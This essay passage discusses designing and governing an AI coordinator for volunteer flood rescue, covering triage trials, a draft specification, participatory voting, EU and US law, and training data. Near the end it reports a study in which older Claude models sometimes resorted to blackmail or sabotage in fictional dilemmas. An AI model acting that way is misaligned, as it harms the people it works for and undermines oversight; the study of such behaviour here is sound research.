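Other sources of information may be more useful. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) combined recordings from Bergen, Norway, with hospital and prescription records that call-takers can't readily see. Its model identified nine of 14 strokes that the call centre had missed, and correctly ruled out stroke in nine of 41 false alarms. These numbers are very small and come from past calls, and the model also wrongly flagged about one in five patients who weren't having a stroke. At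 that rate, it would soon have the same problem with false alarms as the Copenhagen system.

The same limit applies to human approval. If household A's message doesn't mention the relative upstairs who depends on an oxygen machine, the software and the human coordinator can both read it carefully and still rank the household too low. Their agreement doesn't independently check the facts the way a phone call to the house would.

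### From ambulances to volunteer crews

The MADLAD trial tested triage with most of the allocation problem deliberately removed. Dispatchers were told to exclude a situation if the patients' locations affected the choice of ambulance, or if someone faced an additional danger at the scene, such as hypothermia from lying outdoors. Those considerations are much of what makes a flood difficult, and they could decide whether the boat goes to A or B.

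It also counted a decision as complete once the dispatcher had assigned an ambulance. A volunteer crew can refuse, so a trial with volunteers would have to record which household the crew reached. It would also have to count harm to the crew, which neither ambulance trial measured. The absence of reported safety problems among Swedish patients is no evidence that a similar score would be safe for a volunteer crew in a boat.

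The staff were different too. Nurses took the calls in Sweden, and the Copenhagen dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. Spangler and colleagues expect a score like theirs to help more where staff have less training. That seems plausible for a volunteer coordinator with no medical background, but they may also find it harder to notice a wrong score, as the inexperienced radiologists did with misleading mammogram ratings.

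Volunteer organisations could still borrow the Swedish design. An AI coordinator could rank requests for welfare checks in dry streets, show its ranking for a random half of the decisions, and ask volunteers to record how urgent each need turned out to be. One town would probably never have enough cases, since MADLAD took almost four years to collect 1,245 situations from regions with half a million people. Several organisations would have to agree on a measure of urgency and pool their results.

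## Writing down who decides and by what priorities

Unlike the programs in the Swedish and Danish trials, which each had one narrow job, an AI coordinator in a flood has many. The organisation running it has to decide how bad a missed emergency is, how much risk a crew may take and which decisions wait for a person. If the answers exist only in a program's settings or one manager's memory, whoever is on duty overnight can't check them. A specification is a document that states these answers, and it should be precise enough that the software, the human coordinator and a crew leader would all treat the same request the same way.

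### One page for the flood

The draft below is for the organisation that runs the two boats, which has a committee in charge of it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Rule | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without approval | The AI coordinator may read, translate and merge messages, ring households, ask crews for their position, warn them of danger, send a crew to wait at the slipway, and assign work in dry streets. | The committee. The human coordinator may withdraw a permission at any time. |
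| Needs approval | It proposes each boat launch on a route that a crew leader has assessed in the past 30 minutes, with a deadline and a default. For any other route, it stops and asks. | The committee, if the crew leaders agree. |
| Order of help | While the boats can reach everyone in time, the people in most danger come first. After that, choose the plan likely to rescue the most people. If it leaves a household below a 25% chance and another plan would lift that household to 25% or more, show both and ask. Draw lots if the expected totals are within 0.05. | The committee, after consulting residents. |
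| Costs | Leaving one person in danger without help costs 100 points, a boat trip 5 and a phone call 1. | The committee, after consulting residents. |
| Forbidden grounds | Race, religion, sex, nationality, language, income and local standing never count, for households or volunteers. A resident's age or disability counts only as evidence of present danger or of the equipment needed. Boarding time may affect which crew goes, but not who waits. | The committee, but never during a flood. |
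| Volunteers | Anyone may refuse a task without giving a reason. No trip may have an estimated capsize risk above 1 in 100. The limits are eight hours on duty and two alerts a day. After a distressing call, alerts stop until someone has spoken to the volunteer and the volunteer wants to start again. | The committee, if the volunteers' representatives agree. The human coordinator may tighten a limit at any time. |
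| Lost contact | Try the human coordinator, then the deputy, by phone and radio. If neither answers, crews may launch only on assessed routes, under the default plan. A crew that loses contact finishes its rescue if its leader thinks that is safe, then returns. | The committee, if the crew leaders agree. |
| Records and changes | Log every ranking, message, approval, override and change to this page, with the time and the person responsible. The AI coordinator can't edit the page, which expires after a year. | The committee. |

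The page lists costs rather than a fixed ratio between them so that the software can recalculate the threshold as the queue changes. Because the order of help depends on the number of people, someone who lives alone will tend to wait behind a family. The 25% minimum limits that disadvantage, and the committee has to be willing to defend both choices to residents.

During a flood, the human coordinator can make the volunteers' limits stricter but can't relax them. When a family is stranded on a roof, the coordinator may well want to accept a higher risk of capsizing, but the crew would bear that risk. The drawback is that a badly chosen limit stays in force when it does the most harm. The coordinator can still ask a crew leader to look at the water again, which may correct the estimate without changing the limit.

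An organisation can test the wording with little effort by having two people separately apply the page to 20 requests from an earlier flood and compare answers. If they disagree about whether a crew leader who saw the river from a bridge has "assessed" the route, the software will also have trouble applying that word.

### Rules, objectives and written principles

Because the capsize limit is a fixed rule, anyone can check whether a trip complied with it, and a persuasive caller can't get the software to waive it. But fixed rules work badly in cases that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. For example, the 30-minute limit on route assessments would delay a boat bound for a street where the water has been still all day. Adding exceptions helps until there are so many that they contradict each other.

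"The plan likely to rescue the most people" is a numerical objective, which a program can use to compare hundreds of plans that no rule covers. But the program will ignore anything missing from the formula, such as the danger to crew 2 in the matching example. A convenient measure can also replace the real aim. If the committee scored the system on requests closed per hour, the system would put ten households with wet carpets ahead of one person on a roof.

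A written principle, such as the ban on favouring people for their local standing, needs interpretation. A language model can apply it to a text that mentions a friendship with the mayor without a list of suspicious phrases, but it may interpret the same principle differently when the wording changes. Writing a priority into the instructions also doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. Some of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested hardly responded to a stated cost ratio when reasoning was turned off.

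For the boats, fixed rules should therefore set the safety limits and the approvals, and an optimiser should choose among the plans those rules allow. A language model can read the messages and alert the human coordinator to cases that the rules seem to handle badly, but it should not be able to grant exceptions. A needless alert then takes a minute of the coordinator's time, though a misread message can still put a household too low in the queue.

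Companies that make language models also publish documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies mainly on judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. On long tasks, it encourages Claude to avoid needless waiting, for example by asking a question and carrying on with other work. It advises particular caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It directs Claude to refer people to emergency services when life is at risk, even if the business using the model has restricted it to other subjects.

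OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) asks an agent to stay within an agreed scope that covers its goals, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. The agent should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. The spec also ranks instructions by who gave them. Text from an outside source, such as a forwarded demand that the boat go to one house first, is information for the model to consider and has no authority.

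Both documents support asking before an irreversible step, but neither specifies which steps are irreversible in a flood. The software handles an order to launch a boat like any other text message. The organisation has to identify such steps itself, and it shouldn't rely on the model to remember them. Ordinary code can hold a launch message until someone records an approval.

### How 412 Food Rescue built a policy by vote

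The committee also needs a fair way to choose the numbers. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe the fullest attempt to let the people affected do this. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, the platform whose volunteer alerts Tang and colleagues later studied, on which organisation should receive each food donation. A nearby recipient saves the volunteer driving time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest would favour recipients there. Staff made these choices by hand, sometimes more than 100 a day each, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

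Over a year, the researchers worked with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed on eight factors, including travel time, local poverty, number of clients and weeks since the last donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have led participants to make assumptions about the clients' race, sex or age.

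A program then looked for weights that would explain each person's answers. It gave recipient x a score of

μᵢ(x) = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the recipient's factors, scaled from 0 to 1, and the βs are person i's weights. The model assumes some random variation in each judgement, so it predicts that people will be less consistent when two scores are close.

In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Thirteen later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models. The researchers then tested the learned models and the written rules on 50 new comparisons, showed each person where the two disagreed, and asked which represented them better, without saying which was which. Ten of the 15 people who reached this step chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Across the 14 people with complete results,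 the learned models matched an average of 83% of answers and the written rules 78%.

Every model then voted on each donation by ranking all the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, a recipient in position k out of m gets m − k points, and the one with the most points comes first. All but one of the participants thought the groups should have unequal influence. The average of their proposals gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group's votes were divided equally among its members, so one employee's model counted about five times as much as one volunteer's.

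The software showed a dispatcher the top 12 recipients, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher made the final choice. Almost all participants liked this arrangement, mainly because a dispatcher might have information the software lacked.

Lee and colleagues tested the voting system on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its first choices with what staff had done.

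| | Staff decisions | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Equity therefore improved without longer trips. This was possible because staff hadn't been carefully weighing equity against trip length. According to the paper, the distribution was uneven partly because staff tended to remember organisations they had used recently. A system that already made efficient choices would probably have to give up some efficiency to gain equity.

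Choosing an eligible recipient at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so a more equal distribution is weak evidence for the voting method. The higher poverty rate is better evidence, because it reflects a priority that all the participants' models shared. The test used past data and applied only some of the constraints that staff had faced, such as opening hours. It also did not compare the method with a formula written by one competent manager, which might have done as well.

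### Objections to letting people's models vote

The most serious objection is that the people with most at stake were absent. No models were built for the clients who ate the food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, and staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. All but one of the participants were white. A flood committee could repeat this mistake by meeting in the evening and in English, which would exclude many of the residents who would have most trouble calling for help. To include them, it would have to recruit them deliberately and pay for their time. Still, an imperfect group is usually better informed than a manager working alone. 412 Food Rescue's staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about travel time, but many of the volunteers' models also gave weight to need.

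Preferences also depend on how someone asks about them. One employee favoured poor areas when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared particular cases. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. Another participant chose his own rules over a learned model because he thought policy should come from principles, even though the rules matched 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. Accuracy can't settle which of them was right, since people may want to correct their quick answers. People also changed their minds during the study, but a stored model still votes according to its owner's old views. The final system also kept the models of people who left early. If the specification has an expiry date, someone at least has to ask again.

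A harder problem is that a majority can outvote the same minority every time. Suppose that whenever a house in the town centre and an outlying farm both need a boat, 80 of 100 residents' models rank the house first and 20 rank the farm first. The farms would always lose. This was less of a problem in food rescue because participants agreed on the main priorities and differed mostly about their weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing where opinions are polarised. A vote during the flood should therefore not be able to remove the 25% minimum or the forbidden grounds.

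The Borda rule has another defect that matters in an emergency, because a new call for help can reverse the order of two earlier ones. Suppose three models rank household A above B and two rank B above A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Then household C calls. The first three models rank the households A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, the totals are now 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so B gets the boat. This would be hard to explain to household A, since no model changed its ranking of A against B and C came last.

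Before the flood, the committee should use such models to find out what residents and volunteers want, and then set the numbers itself. Lee and colleagues call this indirect participation and note that the organisation keeps control of the design. This gives residents less power than a live vote would, but they know who is responsible for the result.

### The European Union's AI Act

Some of what the specification covers will be a legal requirement in the European Union. The EU's 2024 AI Act allows "high-risk" systems only under certain conditions. Point 5(d) of its Annex III classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency first response services or set their priorities, or triage emergency patients.

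A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists as high-risk both software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue for a call-taker to act on and software that recommends where to send staff in a wildfire. Software that only transcribes calls falls outside point 5(d), and a display that shows a commander where casualties are without ranking them is exempt. In the flood, software that only transcribed household A's call would therefore not be high-risk, but software that ranked A above B or proposed a crew would be if the organisation counts as an emergency service.

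That condition decides whether the law covers volunteer groups. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission looks to each country's law and suggests that emergency services are those the state recognises as such, possibly including organisations that provide search, rescue and evacuation. A volunteer lifeboat service with state recognition would probably qualify, since the definition doesn't depend on pay. Neighbours with a messaging group probably wouldn't. A charity that takes requests on its own number is less certain, because the draft describes an emergency call as involving a call centre run or recognised by the state. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

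Point 4 of the annex covers AI that manages workers, including software that allocates tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. The draft's examples include systems that give less work to people who decline offers or respond slowly. Allocation by availability, location or a required qualification is generally not covered. The point is mainly meant to protect livelihoods and careers, so unpaid volunteers are probably not covered, though crew members paid per call-out might be. If they are, a planner that learns who tends to refuse would need much closer legal attention than one that sends the nearest qualified crew.

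Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the requirement that an organisation using a high-risk system assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A volunteer who can see the AI coordinator's plans but can't stop a launch wouldn't meet that standard. The organisation must also monitor the system, report risks and incidents, keep its logs for at least six months and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A line in the automatic reply might be enough to inform household A. The system's provider has further duties, including risk management, technical documentation and automatic logging. A charity that builds its own system may have both sets of duties.

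These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Systems already in service on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private charity could therefore start using a system in November 2027 and stay exempt for years by leaving its design alone, but the exemption would be a poor reason to delay fixing a bad ranking.

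### Discrimination and public-sector rules in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of point 5(d), so general discrimination law matters more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act does the same for disability. Both can apply to a volunteer group that accepts a federal grant. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments whether or not they receive federal money, so a county must still comply when it uses software to rank calls.

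The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, requires those who distribute federal disaster assistance to do so without discrimination by race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, age, disability, English proficiency or economic status. Private organisations that help distribute it must follow the same rules. A volunteer group in a federally declared disaster could therefore have a legal problem if its ranking puts people lower because they write poor English, even if nobody intended that effect.

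Unintended effects are harder to challenge under Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can sue only over intentional discrimination. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the ban on unintended discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations. Callers whose accents the software misunderstands may therefore have no practical remedy under that law. The organisation has to check for such errors whether or not anyone can sue.

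The main federal rules on public-sector AI are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. It does not bind county dispatch centres or independent boat crews.

Volunteers have less protection. Federal employment discrimination law covers employees, and courts often exclude unpaid volunteers who receive no significant benefits. An AI coordinator that never offered women volunteers a place in the boat might not violate that law. The flood specification therefore applies its forbidden grounds to choosing volunteers as well as ranking households.

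## Training from incident records and expert judgements

A specification can put the people in most danger first, but the software still has to recognise danger in a short text message and estimate which crew will reach them. It learns to do this from examples. Most of the examples an organisation already has are in its incident records, which store the calls, times, assignments, messages, outcomes and later reviews for each emergency. Organisations keep these records to manage crews, meet reporting rules and answer complaints, so the records leave out much of what the software needs to learn to make good decisions.

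### What the records contain

Ambulance services have some of the most standardised records. NEMSIS, the American standard, defines hundreds of fields, including these.

| Field | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| eDispatch.01 | The type of complaint that dispatch reported to the crew | The caller's own words |
| eDispatch.05 | The priority given to the patient during the call | The reason for it, and who else was waiting |
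| eTimes.01, .03 and .06 | When the call came in, when the crew was notified and when it arrived | Which other crews were free, and where they were |
| eSituation.13 | How ill the patient was when the crew first assessed them | How ill the patient was when someone called |
| eOutcome.01 and .02 | Where the patient went after the emergency department and after the hospital stay | What would have happened with another crew |

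Each incident record describes one crew's response, so a call that nobody went to has no record. The outcome fields are often empty because the hospital has to send that information back. NFIRS, for decades the American fire service's national database, has a code for swift-water rescues and counts the vehicles and people that attended, but it doesn't show which other calls were waiting either.

A volunteer app can log whom it alerted, where they were and whether they accepted. But if someone didn't reply, the log doesn't show whether they thought the floodwater was too dangerous or were just asleep. It also doesn't include neighbours who reached the house before any volunteer.

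After-action reviews, the reports that organisations write after an emergency, are more likely to give people's reasons. However, they tend to cover the incidents that went badly, and the reviewers know how each one ended. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that knowing an outcome made people think it had been more predictable. A reviewer who knows about the oxygen machine at household A may therefore see an obvious warning in a text that mentioned only water in the kitchen.

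### When the outcome depends on who went

Suppose the log from earlier floods covers 200 boat trips.

| Successful rescues | Crew 1 | Crew 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast water | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Still water | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All trips | 75 of 100 (75%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

Crew 1 did better in both kinds of water but has the lower total because coordinators kept giving it the hard rescues. A program trained on the totals would choose crew 2 for a household in fast water, lowering that household's chance of rescue from 70% to 50%.

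The usual correction is to compare the crews as though both had faced the same mix of conditions:

Σ P(w) × P(rescue | crew, w)

Here w is the kind of water and P(w) is its share of all trips, which is one half for each kind. This gives crew 1 a success rate of 82.5% and crew 2 a rate of 70%.

The correction works only if someone recorded the speed of the water. If coordinators also sent crew 1 whenever a caller sounded terrified, and nobody logged that, the comparison would still be unfair. If crew 2 had never gone into fast water, the log would contain no evidence of how it would do there. Gaps like this also limit attempts to test a new policy on old logs.

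Triage has the same problem. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Similarly, if people on oxygen always got the first boat in earlier floods, a program might learn that they can safely wait.

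### Unreported needs and unfair choices

Suppose 100 households in the town centre and 100 on outlying farms need help, but only 90 in the centre and 40 on the farms manage to call. A program that learns from calls will estimate that the centre has more than twice as much need as the farms, and may recommend keeping both boats there. The crews will then find and record more people in the centre, and training on those records will make the next version's estimate even less accurate.

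Duplicate reports can reveal part of the gap. Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg (2024) studied New Yorkers' reports of problems such as fallen trees. The first report shows that a problem exists, so the time until the next one indicates how readily people in that area report problems. The method needs at least one report, so it can't help with a street that has lost its phone signal. To find such streets, the organisation has to compare its calls with flood maps, power cuts and door-to-door checks.

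Even a complete log would record who got help rather than who needed it. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised their share of the extra-care places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

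An AI coordinator that measured need by how often a street had received a boat would repeat that mistake. Deleting race from the data wouldn't prevent it, because an address can carry much of the same information. The uneven staff decisions at 412 Food Rescue would have made poor training data for the same reason.

### Four ways to train

The simplest approach is imitation. The program learns to give a high probability π to whatever the coordinator did, by maximising

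Σ log π(aₜ | xₜ)

where xₜ is the information on record at decision t and aₜ is the action the coordinator took. Imitation doesn't need outcomes, and it can pick up local knowledge, such as which lane floods first. But it also learns the coordinators' mistakes and favouritism. If they acted on something they heard over the radio, the program will attribute the decision to whatever happened to be in the log.

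A model trained to predict outcomes can do better than the people who made the original decisions. The risk score in the MADLAD trial was a model of this kind. The weaknesses of this approach are that outcomes depend on who went, as with the two boat crews, and that the recorded outcomes may not be the ones that matter most.

Experts can instead compare pairs of requests, much as the participants at 412 Food Rescue compared recipients. A standard model of such answers, called Bradley–Terry, gives each request a score s:

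P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If three-quarters of the experts put A first, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. The program then learns to predict scores from the content of the requests. Experts can compare cases that have never occurred, and they don't have to accept the way earlier coordinators shared out help. However, a 75% majority might mean that every expert was slightly unsure, or that three-quarters of them always favour the larger household and the rest always favour the one in most danger. The score would be the same in both cases, so the organisation should also keep a separate record of each expert's answers.

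In simulation, the program tries out decisions in an artificial emergency and learns to repeat the ones that score well. It can send each of two crews to the same house in separate runs and compare the results, whereas a real log records only what happened with the crew that was sent. It can also practise for rare events such as a dam failure. But it learns the simulator's errors too. If simulated volunteers never refuse a task, for example, the program gets no practice in planning for refusals.

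*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for emergency calls in which one language model plays the caller and another plays the dispatcher. The caller's situation comes from hospital records, and five real 911 transcripts guide how the caller talks. The caller may be the patient, a relative, a bystander or somebody who speaks little of the dispatcher's language. At each turn, a classifier assigns the call to one of 32 complaint types or to "Lack of Information", and the dispatcher receives the instructions for that type.

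Four doctors rated 100 simulated calls. The dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of them and gave advice in 91%. In 37% of calls, the doctors gave the number of questions only a middling rating. Li and colleagues examined the failures and found that the dispatcher sometimes asked too many questions and sometimes settled on the wrong complaint too early. An AI coordinator has to avoid both errors when it rings household A.

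These ratings are weak evidence about real calls. The same five transcripts shaped both the caller and the dispatcher, so the dispatcher was unusually well prepared for those callers. Hospital records also exclude people who never reached a hospital. There was no queue, and language models stood in for the police and fire services. A simulator for the flood would need several households competing for two boats, crews that sometimes refuse, and people in danger who never call.

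An organisation can combine these methods. For the boats, it could use past outcomes to estimate each crew's chances, expert comparisons to rank different kinds of danger, and simulation to prepare for surges. Imitation is best kept for routine work such as merging duplicate messages, where past decisions are easy to check.

### Turning a reviewed incident into training cases

Suppose household A texted at 14:52 about water in the kitchen, and the coordinator ranked the request low. At 15:20 a neighbour rang to say that the power was out and that a relative upstairs depended on an oxygen machine. A review later concluded that the household should have been ranked higher.

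The right response to the 14:52 text was to ring and ask whether anyone there was unable to move or relied on powered equipment. Labelling the text "urgent" would teach the program to treat every report of a wet kitchen as an emergency, because nothing in it distinguishes household A from a family with a wet floor.

To produce labels like this, the organisation first has to reconstruct what the coordinator knew at each decision and remove any information that came later. It then lists the available actions, including waiting, asking a question and any option nobody considered at the time. Several reviewers who weren't involved in the incident and don't know how it ended independently choose an action and write down their reasons.

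Disagreements between reviewers are useful. If two reviewers disagree because they have guessed different speeds for the water, the right answer is to find out how fast it is. If they agree on the facts but not on whom to favour, the right answer is to ask the human coordinator, unless the specification already settles this.

| What the AI coordinator knows | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Household A has water in the kitchen | Ring and ask about mobility and medical equipment |
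| Someone at A depends on an oxygen machine and the power is out | Move A up the queue and propose a crew |
| Nobody has assessed the current on the only route to A | Get a crew ready and ask, but launch nobody |
| The plan with the most expected rescues leaves B with a 20% chance, and another would raise it to 40% | Show the human coordinator both plans |
| An elderly resident in a dry street wants someone to call round, and two volunteers are free | Assign a volunteer without asking |

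The last row is meant to stop the program from asking about everything. Reviews focus on failures, and a question would have prevented many of them, so a training set made only from reviews would contain far too many questions. The organisation should add cases from ordinary shifts in which the coordinator was right to go ahead without asking.

The training set should also include altered copies of each case. Changing a family's name or adding spelling mistakes shouldn't change the answer, but raising the floodwater by a metre should. Names and medical details that don't affect the decision should be removed before training.

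Developers should keep all records from some floods out of the training set and use them for testing. If calls from the same night are in both the training and test sets, the program can score well by memorising which bridge was closed.

### Training a system to share a person's priorities

Where the experts' priorities differ, developers can instead make the software follow one person's priorities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, is studying this approach in a programme called In the Moment. Its researchers want to know whether people are more willing to hand over difficult decisions to software that decides as they would. The first phase dealt with military triage.

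*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios that have no single correct answer. The possible answers reflect a high or low level of one of six attributes.

| Attribute | Scenarios | What someone with a high level does |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Keeps to the rules even when an exception would save time |
| Fairness | 6 | Ignores patients' group, identity and past behaviour |
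| Risk aversion | 8 | Accepts a slightly worse average result to avoid the worst ones |
| Continuing care | 12 | Stays with the current patient |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favours people who behaved well or weren't to blame for their injuries |
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Tries to do the most good overall, even if some patients go without care |

In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded a wounded man when the police say he is an armed robber who shot a shop clerk. The clerk is in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one patient. A worker with a high level of continuing care takes the robber, while one with a low level unloads him and takes the clerk.

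To align a model with an attribute, the researchers described the attribute in the prompt and said whether its level should be high or low. They also tried prompting the model ten times, five with the intended level and five with the opposite. Each option's score was the number of times the model chose it under the intended prompt minus the number under the opposite prompt. For example, if the model chose the robber three times out of five when prompted for high continuing care, and once out of five when prompted for low, the robber scored 2 and the clerk −2.

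Without any target, the best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, matched the high and low answers about half the time each. Prompting it with a target raised agreement to 80% for high targets and 76% for low ones, and repeated sampling raised these figures to 83% and 86%. Another model, Falcon 7B, hardly improved. These percentages measure agreement with the labels that the scenario writers assigned, not how well the patients would have done.

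Chen, Wang and colleagues later reported frequent labelling errors in the dataset (*DecisionFlow*, 2025), corrected the scenarios and expanded the set to 200. When GPT-4o answered without explicit reasoning, it matched 88% of the high targets but only 22% of the low ones. These figures add up to 110%, and a model that ignored the target completely would score about 100%, so GPT-4o was mostly choosing the same way whatever the target. A method that made it list and weigh the relevant factors raised its score on the low targets to 68%. These models are now old, and several newer ones that Yamin and colleagues tested followed a stated cost ratio closely.

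In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested how people respond to an aligned AI system. They measured four attributes in 64 American military medical staff: whether they favoured patients who weren't to blame, whether they favoured their own unit, how much they protected themselves, and whether they would leave a patient to search for others. The participants then saw decisions by AI systems that matched their priorities to different degrees. When they had to choose between the aligned system and the unaligned baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

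The effect on trust was much smaller. The correlation between alignment and trust ratings was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in those ratings. Both results can be true, because a slight preference is enough to decide a choice between two systems. The 85% also doesn't measure how often these people would delegate if they could keep the decision for themselves.

British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 at military sites in Colchester and Oxfordshire. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account by Dstl, the British defence laboratory involved, the researchers first used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure how participants weighed factors such as blame, shared military background, and the length and quality of life a patient could expect. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose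 priorities did or didn't match theirs, and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Hiding this kept their opinions of AI from affecting their answers, but the trials therefore didn't test whether people would knowingly delegate to a machine. Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026.

Both studies measure people's willingness to delegate, not whether care improves. The programme's targets have the same limitation. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, which builds systems for the programme, states that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60% to 85% in a second phase on cybersecurity. A system could reach that target by agreeing with its users' mistakes. To find out whether patients benefit, a trial would have to compare how many simulated casualties survive with an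 aligned system, an unaligned one and no AI.

### Favouring one's own unit or the deserving

A rescue service may not want to copy some of the preferences in these studies. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that hits a thief and a person trying to stop the thief, leaving the thief with the worse injuries. An unaligned model chose to treat the thief first, but the same model aligned to high moral desert chose the other person because of their "moral merit".

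The best case for copying such preferences is that when medical facts don't settle a choice, it has to be made on somebody's values. If the system uses the values of the medic in charge, at least an accountable person holds them. Loyalty to one's unit also has a purpose. Soldiers take risks for one another partly because they believe their comrades will rescue them.

But patients can't choose the medic on duty, and their chance of survival shouldn't depend on who it is. For the wounded in war, the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Judgements about what people deserve are also unreliable in an emergency. The ambulance worker has only the police's word that the man is a robber, and deciding on his punishment is a job for a court. Software makes the problem worse by applying one person's favouritism to every case it handles.

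The committee should add blame to the forbidden grounds in its specification. Otherwise, in the flood, a coordinator might decide that household B deserves to wait because it ignored an order to leave. The family may have had no car, or the order may have been in a language they couldn't read, and they would still need rescuing even if they had been careless.

A promise to go first to a capsized volunteer crew is easier to defend than a preference copied from one coordinator, even though it favours the organisation's own people. Without the promise, volunteers might not go out, and then every household would be worse off. The committee can also announce it in advance and apply it to every crew, whereas residents would not see the copied preference.

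Measuring coordinators' preferences can still be useful in training. If a coordinator repeatedly gives lower priority to people who ignored a warning, an instructor can point out the pattern and discuss it with the coordinator before a real flood.

### Deference in an unfamiliar disaster

The training cases that end in a question are meant to teach the AI coordinator to defer. But it could learn from them either to ask whenever nobody has checked that a route is safe, or to ask whenever a message mentions a current. Both lessons produce the same behaviour in a flood. In a chemical leak, only the first would make the coordinator ask before sending volunteers down a street where the wind had changed.

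Earlier training can affect which lesson a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the earlier documents. Training a model first on the organisation's own specification and the reasons for its rules might therefore help it learn the intended lesson.

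*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence that reasons matter. The study used older Claude models that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training them on about 10,000 examples that closely matched the test, all showing good behaviour, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

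The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice, which is quite different from the test. With one twenty-eighth as much text, these conversations worked about as well as the best of the test-like data, and they produced better results on a broader audit. In one conversation, a power-grid engineer wants automatic defences to act on more of the network without approval. Claude declines to choose the limit, but suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps alone and requiring a person's approval for anything that could cut off many customers.

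An organisation could apply these findings by keeping the reviewers' reasons in its training cases and adding examples from other kinds of emergency. But the Claude experiments tested whether a model would break rules to achieve a goal. An AI coordinator may fail to ask simply because it hasn't noticed anything unusual, and ethical reasoning doesn't necessarily help with that. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

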